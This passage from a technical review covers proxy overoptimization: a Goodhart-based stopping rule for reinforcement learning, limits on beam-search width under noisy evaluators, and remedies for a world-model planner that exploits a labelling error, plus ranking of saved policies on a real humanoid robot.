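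### When to stop training

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later steps counting for less. Geometrically, the policy is a point, and the proxy and true rewards are two directions in which that point could move.

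If the designer knows that the angle between these two directions is at most θ, any training step at an angle of less than 90° − θ to the proxy direction must raise the true return. Early steps can follow the proxy direction closely, but later ones have to turn away from it as they reach the limits of what any policy can do. Training should stop when a step's angle to the proxy direction reaches 90° − θ, which is 60° if θ is 30°.

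The rule guarantees that the true return never falls during training, but the designer needs a reliable value for the angle θ without knowing the true reward. The rule can also stop training too soon, because it assumes the true reward lies in the worst direction within that angle. In 30,400 trials in small artificial environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true return fell from its peak in 19.3%, so stopping early could have helped only in those.

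### How many partial solutions to keep

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a limit for beam search, as researchers call a search that keeps only the best partial solutions. The number it keeps is the beam width. In their model, one of n candidates is correct and deserves a score Δ higher than the others, and every score has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest error among the n − 1 wrong candidates averages roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This is less than Δ as long as n is below

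1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

In their version of beam search, a beam of width k extends each partial solution in k ways, producing k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of the candidate limit, rounded down. This is 1 when Δ equals σ, 2 when Δ is 2σ and 9 when Δ is 3σ, so a modest improvement in the evaluator allows a much wider search.

The tests used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions. One evaluator was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the language model itself, and the other was a process reward model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

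| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The results are consistent with a width limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model. But the declines with perplexity are uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. At width 4, a single subject took about a week on one chip, and Dalal and colleagues tested no greater width, so they did not find the width at which the process reward model would fail.

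The formula also applies only when the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, whatever its size, so every added candidate is wrong. If a fixed share of candidates were correct and the errors were still normally distributed, the result from Gui and colleagues would apply, and a larger pool would never lower the chance of choosing a correct one. The limit therefore describes a search that has run out of good continuations better than it describes search in general.

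Designers can't observe Δ or σ directly. Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a few problems with known answers, and checking how far apart the top two scores usually are. In one subject, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections based on perplexity, which suggests many of those choices were close to random.

### A planner that got worse as it searched

The most direct comparison of remedies comes from Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, who studied planning with learned world models. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method. It starts with a normal distribution over sequences of actions and repeats four steps:

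1. Draw 300 sequences from the distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. Keep the 30 sequences whose predicted endings are most similar to a picture of the goal.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to those 30.

After 30 iterations, the planner returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan. Tian and colleagues also ran the plan from every earlier iteration in a conventional simulator, which stood in for the real world. This showed how the true score changed during a single search.

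In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts features of camera images. The success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

Searches went wrong at different points. For 122 of the 148 problems, at least one iteration produced a working plan, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122. If the planner could have stopped each search at the right moment, it would have solved 82% of the problems, compared with 56% if it had stopped every search at the same point, chosen as the best overall. Finding the right moment for each search would have required trying the plans out.

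The researchers traced the failures to an error in the recordings used to train the world model. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The world model learned both and underestimated how far an action would move the agent. The planner exploited this with actions that were too large. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs, but by iteration 20 only 44% did.

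### Remedies after 30 iterations

The next table compares the remedies on three tasks. In Cube, a robot arm must move a cube, and TwoRoom is another navigation task. Both used a different world model, LeWM, and had 200 problems each. The figures are success rates for a single plan with no replanning.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Clipping actions to the recorded range | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
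| Early stopping | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Penalty for ensemble disagreement | 0.61 | not tested | not tested |
| Reading back individual actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Reading back the sum of each five actions | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Correcting the training labels | 0.82–0.85 | not tested | not tested |

Clipping helped on Wall, where the exploit used oversized actions. On Cube, only 3% of planned actions were outside the recorded range, and clipping left the share of lost problems (those an earlier plan solved but the final plan failed) at 16%. On TwoRoom, clipping cut that share from 7% to 1% but lowered success by 7 points. A remedy can therefore almost eliminate the decline during a search and still leave the designer with a worse plan.

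The researchers chose the early-stopping iteration using a separate set of problems. The ensemble combined the original world model with four retrained ones. Those four were probably trained on the same faulty recordings, so all five models could share the error, which would explain why the penalty recovered only part of the loss.

Reading actions back tests whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. The world models predict one new state for every five actions. A small network looks at two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then minimizes

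predicted cost + λ × average of (planned sum − estimated sum)²

If the plan contains huge actions but the agent is predicted to move only a short way, the two sums differ and the penalty is large. The network estimates a sum because it can't recover the individual actions from two states. For example, moving forward 1, 1 and 0 units leads to the same place as moving 0, 0 and 2. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover individual actions did no better than guessing their average, whereas the sum was almost perfectly predictable.

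The check rejects an exploit only if the penalty outweighs the exploit's advantage in predicted cost. It would probably miss an exploit whose predicted movements matched its actions. For example, if the world model wrongly predicted that an agent could walk through a wall at normal speed, the estimated sums would match the planned ones. On Wall, the check reduced lost problems from 52% to 10%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where Tian and colleagues measured it.

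Correcting the labels worked best because it removed the error itself. The share of lost problems fell to between 3% and 5%. Extra training alone does not explain the improvement, since on 50 problems the same training reached 0.84 with corrected labels but only 0.42 with the original ones. However, someone first had to discover that the labels were wrong, and the world model's ordinary test error had looked normal.

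### Larger budgets

Tian and colleagues then increased the search budget by either tripling the candidates per iteration or doubling the iterations. "With check" refers to reading back the sums.

| Candidates × iterations | Wall, no remedy | Wall, with check | Cube, no remedy | Cube, with check | TwoRoom, no remedy | TwoRoom, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
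| 900 × 30 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 300 × 60 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The check did better than the unmodified planner at every budget. On Cube and TwoRoom, its success rate changed by at most 4 points, which could be chance. On Wall, the rate fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the number of iterations doubled, or about 16 fewer problems solved. The check made overoptimization slower and less severe but did not prevent it on Wall.

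Success fell when the iterations were doubled, which took 18,000 plan evaluations, but not when the candidates per iteration were tripled, which took 27,000. The total number of candidates therefore doesn't explain the decline. A likely reason is that each iteration shifts the distribution towards whatever scored well before, so small errors can build up. Extra candidates within an iteration search the same distribution more thoroughly.

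The comparison tested only the unmodified planner and the check on sums at these larger budgets. Clipping, the ensemble penalty, reading back individual actions and correcting the labels were all run with 300 candidates and 30 iterations. The corrected world models lost few problems up to that point, but it is not known whether this would hold after 60 iterations. The comparison also left out several remedies, including adversarial world modelling and penalties for departing from recorded behaviour.

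### When no repair is needed

Some searches did not need a remedy. Tian and colleagues examined thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including a second planner called MPPI, which averages the sampled plans with more weight on those that score well. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8%:

| World model and task | Planner | Problems lost | Success, no remedy | Success, with check |
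|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 15 of 178 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 12 of 165 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 3 of 48 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0 of 46 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check brought no statistically significant gain in any of these six cases and lowered the measured success rate in five. It raised success in all seven cases that needed repair, but by very different amounts. With JEPA-WM on Wall, MPPI improved from 0.56 to 0.94, while on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the cross-entropy method improved only from 0.37 to 0.41. Running about 50 problems and counting how many the planner loses is therefore a useful first step, though it requires a trustworthy environment for trying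 the plans.

A designer without such an environment would struggle to recognize a bad plan from the world model's own output, judging by several scores that Tian and colleagues tested. They measured how well each score separated plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working after an earlier success, using AUC, where 0.5 again means guessing. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted ending to the nearest training example, a common measure of novelty, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

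These scores failed because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked like the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real images were. Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, reaching 0.63, but reached at most 0.56 on Cube. A penalty can still help without identifying every bad plan, because it only has to change how the planner ranks candidates during the search.

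Replanning is another defence, because the agent sees where its first actions really led before it continues. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and then allows a new plan. With two plans, the unmodified planner solved 88% of the problems and the planner with the check solved 89%, which is at least as good as a single plan with corrected labels. On Cube, where each search ran longer, replanning alone solved 70% and replanning with the check solved 81%.

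### Why an earlier study found no problem

These failures seem to conflict with the 2025 maze test by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the cross-entropy method reduced both the predicted and the real distance to the goal. They suggested that sampling many plans makes the method more robust to model errors. They also used DINO-WM, with the same 300 candidates, 30 survivors and 30 iterations, but measured the gap only on PointMaze.

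The later results agree with that measurement. Tian and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method solved all 50 problems on PointMaze and lost none. On Wall, with the same kind of world model, it lost 52% of the problems it had solved. Its apparent robustness on PointMaze therefore seems to depend on the world model being accurate for that task. Agrawal and colleagues reported an 82% success rate for the planner on Wall, but this doesn't contradict the other results because they allowed up to ten rounds of replanning, which can hide the failure of a single long search.

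### Choosing among trained policies on a real robot

All of these planning results come from simulated tasks. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, used a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot to test the related choice of which saved version of a policy to deploy. During training, a policy's simulated reward typically rises and then fluctuates around a steady level, and the version with the highest simulated reward may not be the best on the real robot.

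The researchers ran 13 saved policies on the robot as it stepped in place, and five as it crossed foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. They checked how well different simulations predicted how the policies ranked on the real robot. One simulation copied the test conditions as closely as possible. Another covered a wider range of conditions by pushing the robot's feet and ankles with forces of up to 20 newtons. In a third, a trained adversary pushed the robot wherever it could do the most harm. The researchers used these simulations only to rank finished policies, not to train them.

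A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For stepping in place, training reward correlated negatively with real performance. The closely matched simulation and the adversarial one both had correlations below 0.25, with the adversarial one slightly worse. On rough ground, the simulation with random pushes ranked the five policies perfectly under the full reward. Under a reward for stability alone, its correlation was −0.3, the same as the simulation without pushes.

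Khor and Weng propose a pessimistic alternative that ranks policies by a worst-case average reward. They record the states each policy visits in simulation and give more weight to those with low rewards, limiting how far the new weights may depart from the original ones. The correlation between this average and real performance reached 0.55 for stepping in place and 0.9 for stability on rough ground.

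Those are the best results among several settings of the limit, and the researchers identified them by comparing with the real robot. With only five policies, a random ranking would reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. The researchers also offer a proof that the worst-case average always predicts rankings at least as well as the ordinary one, but the proof assumes that the new weights always make rewards less variable, and sometimes they make them more variable. If a policy earns 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, shifting weight until half of it falls on the zeros raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.25.

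SPOTA's stopping rule, like these rankings, evaluates a policy using only simulated results. The robot tests show how unreliable such evaluations can be, even after training has settled. But Khor and Weng report only how well each method ranked the policies. They don't report how real performance changed with the length of training, so their results can't show whether real performance had peaked earlier.
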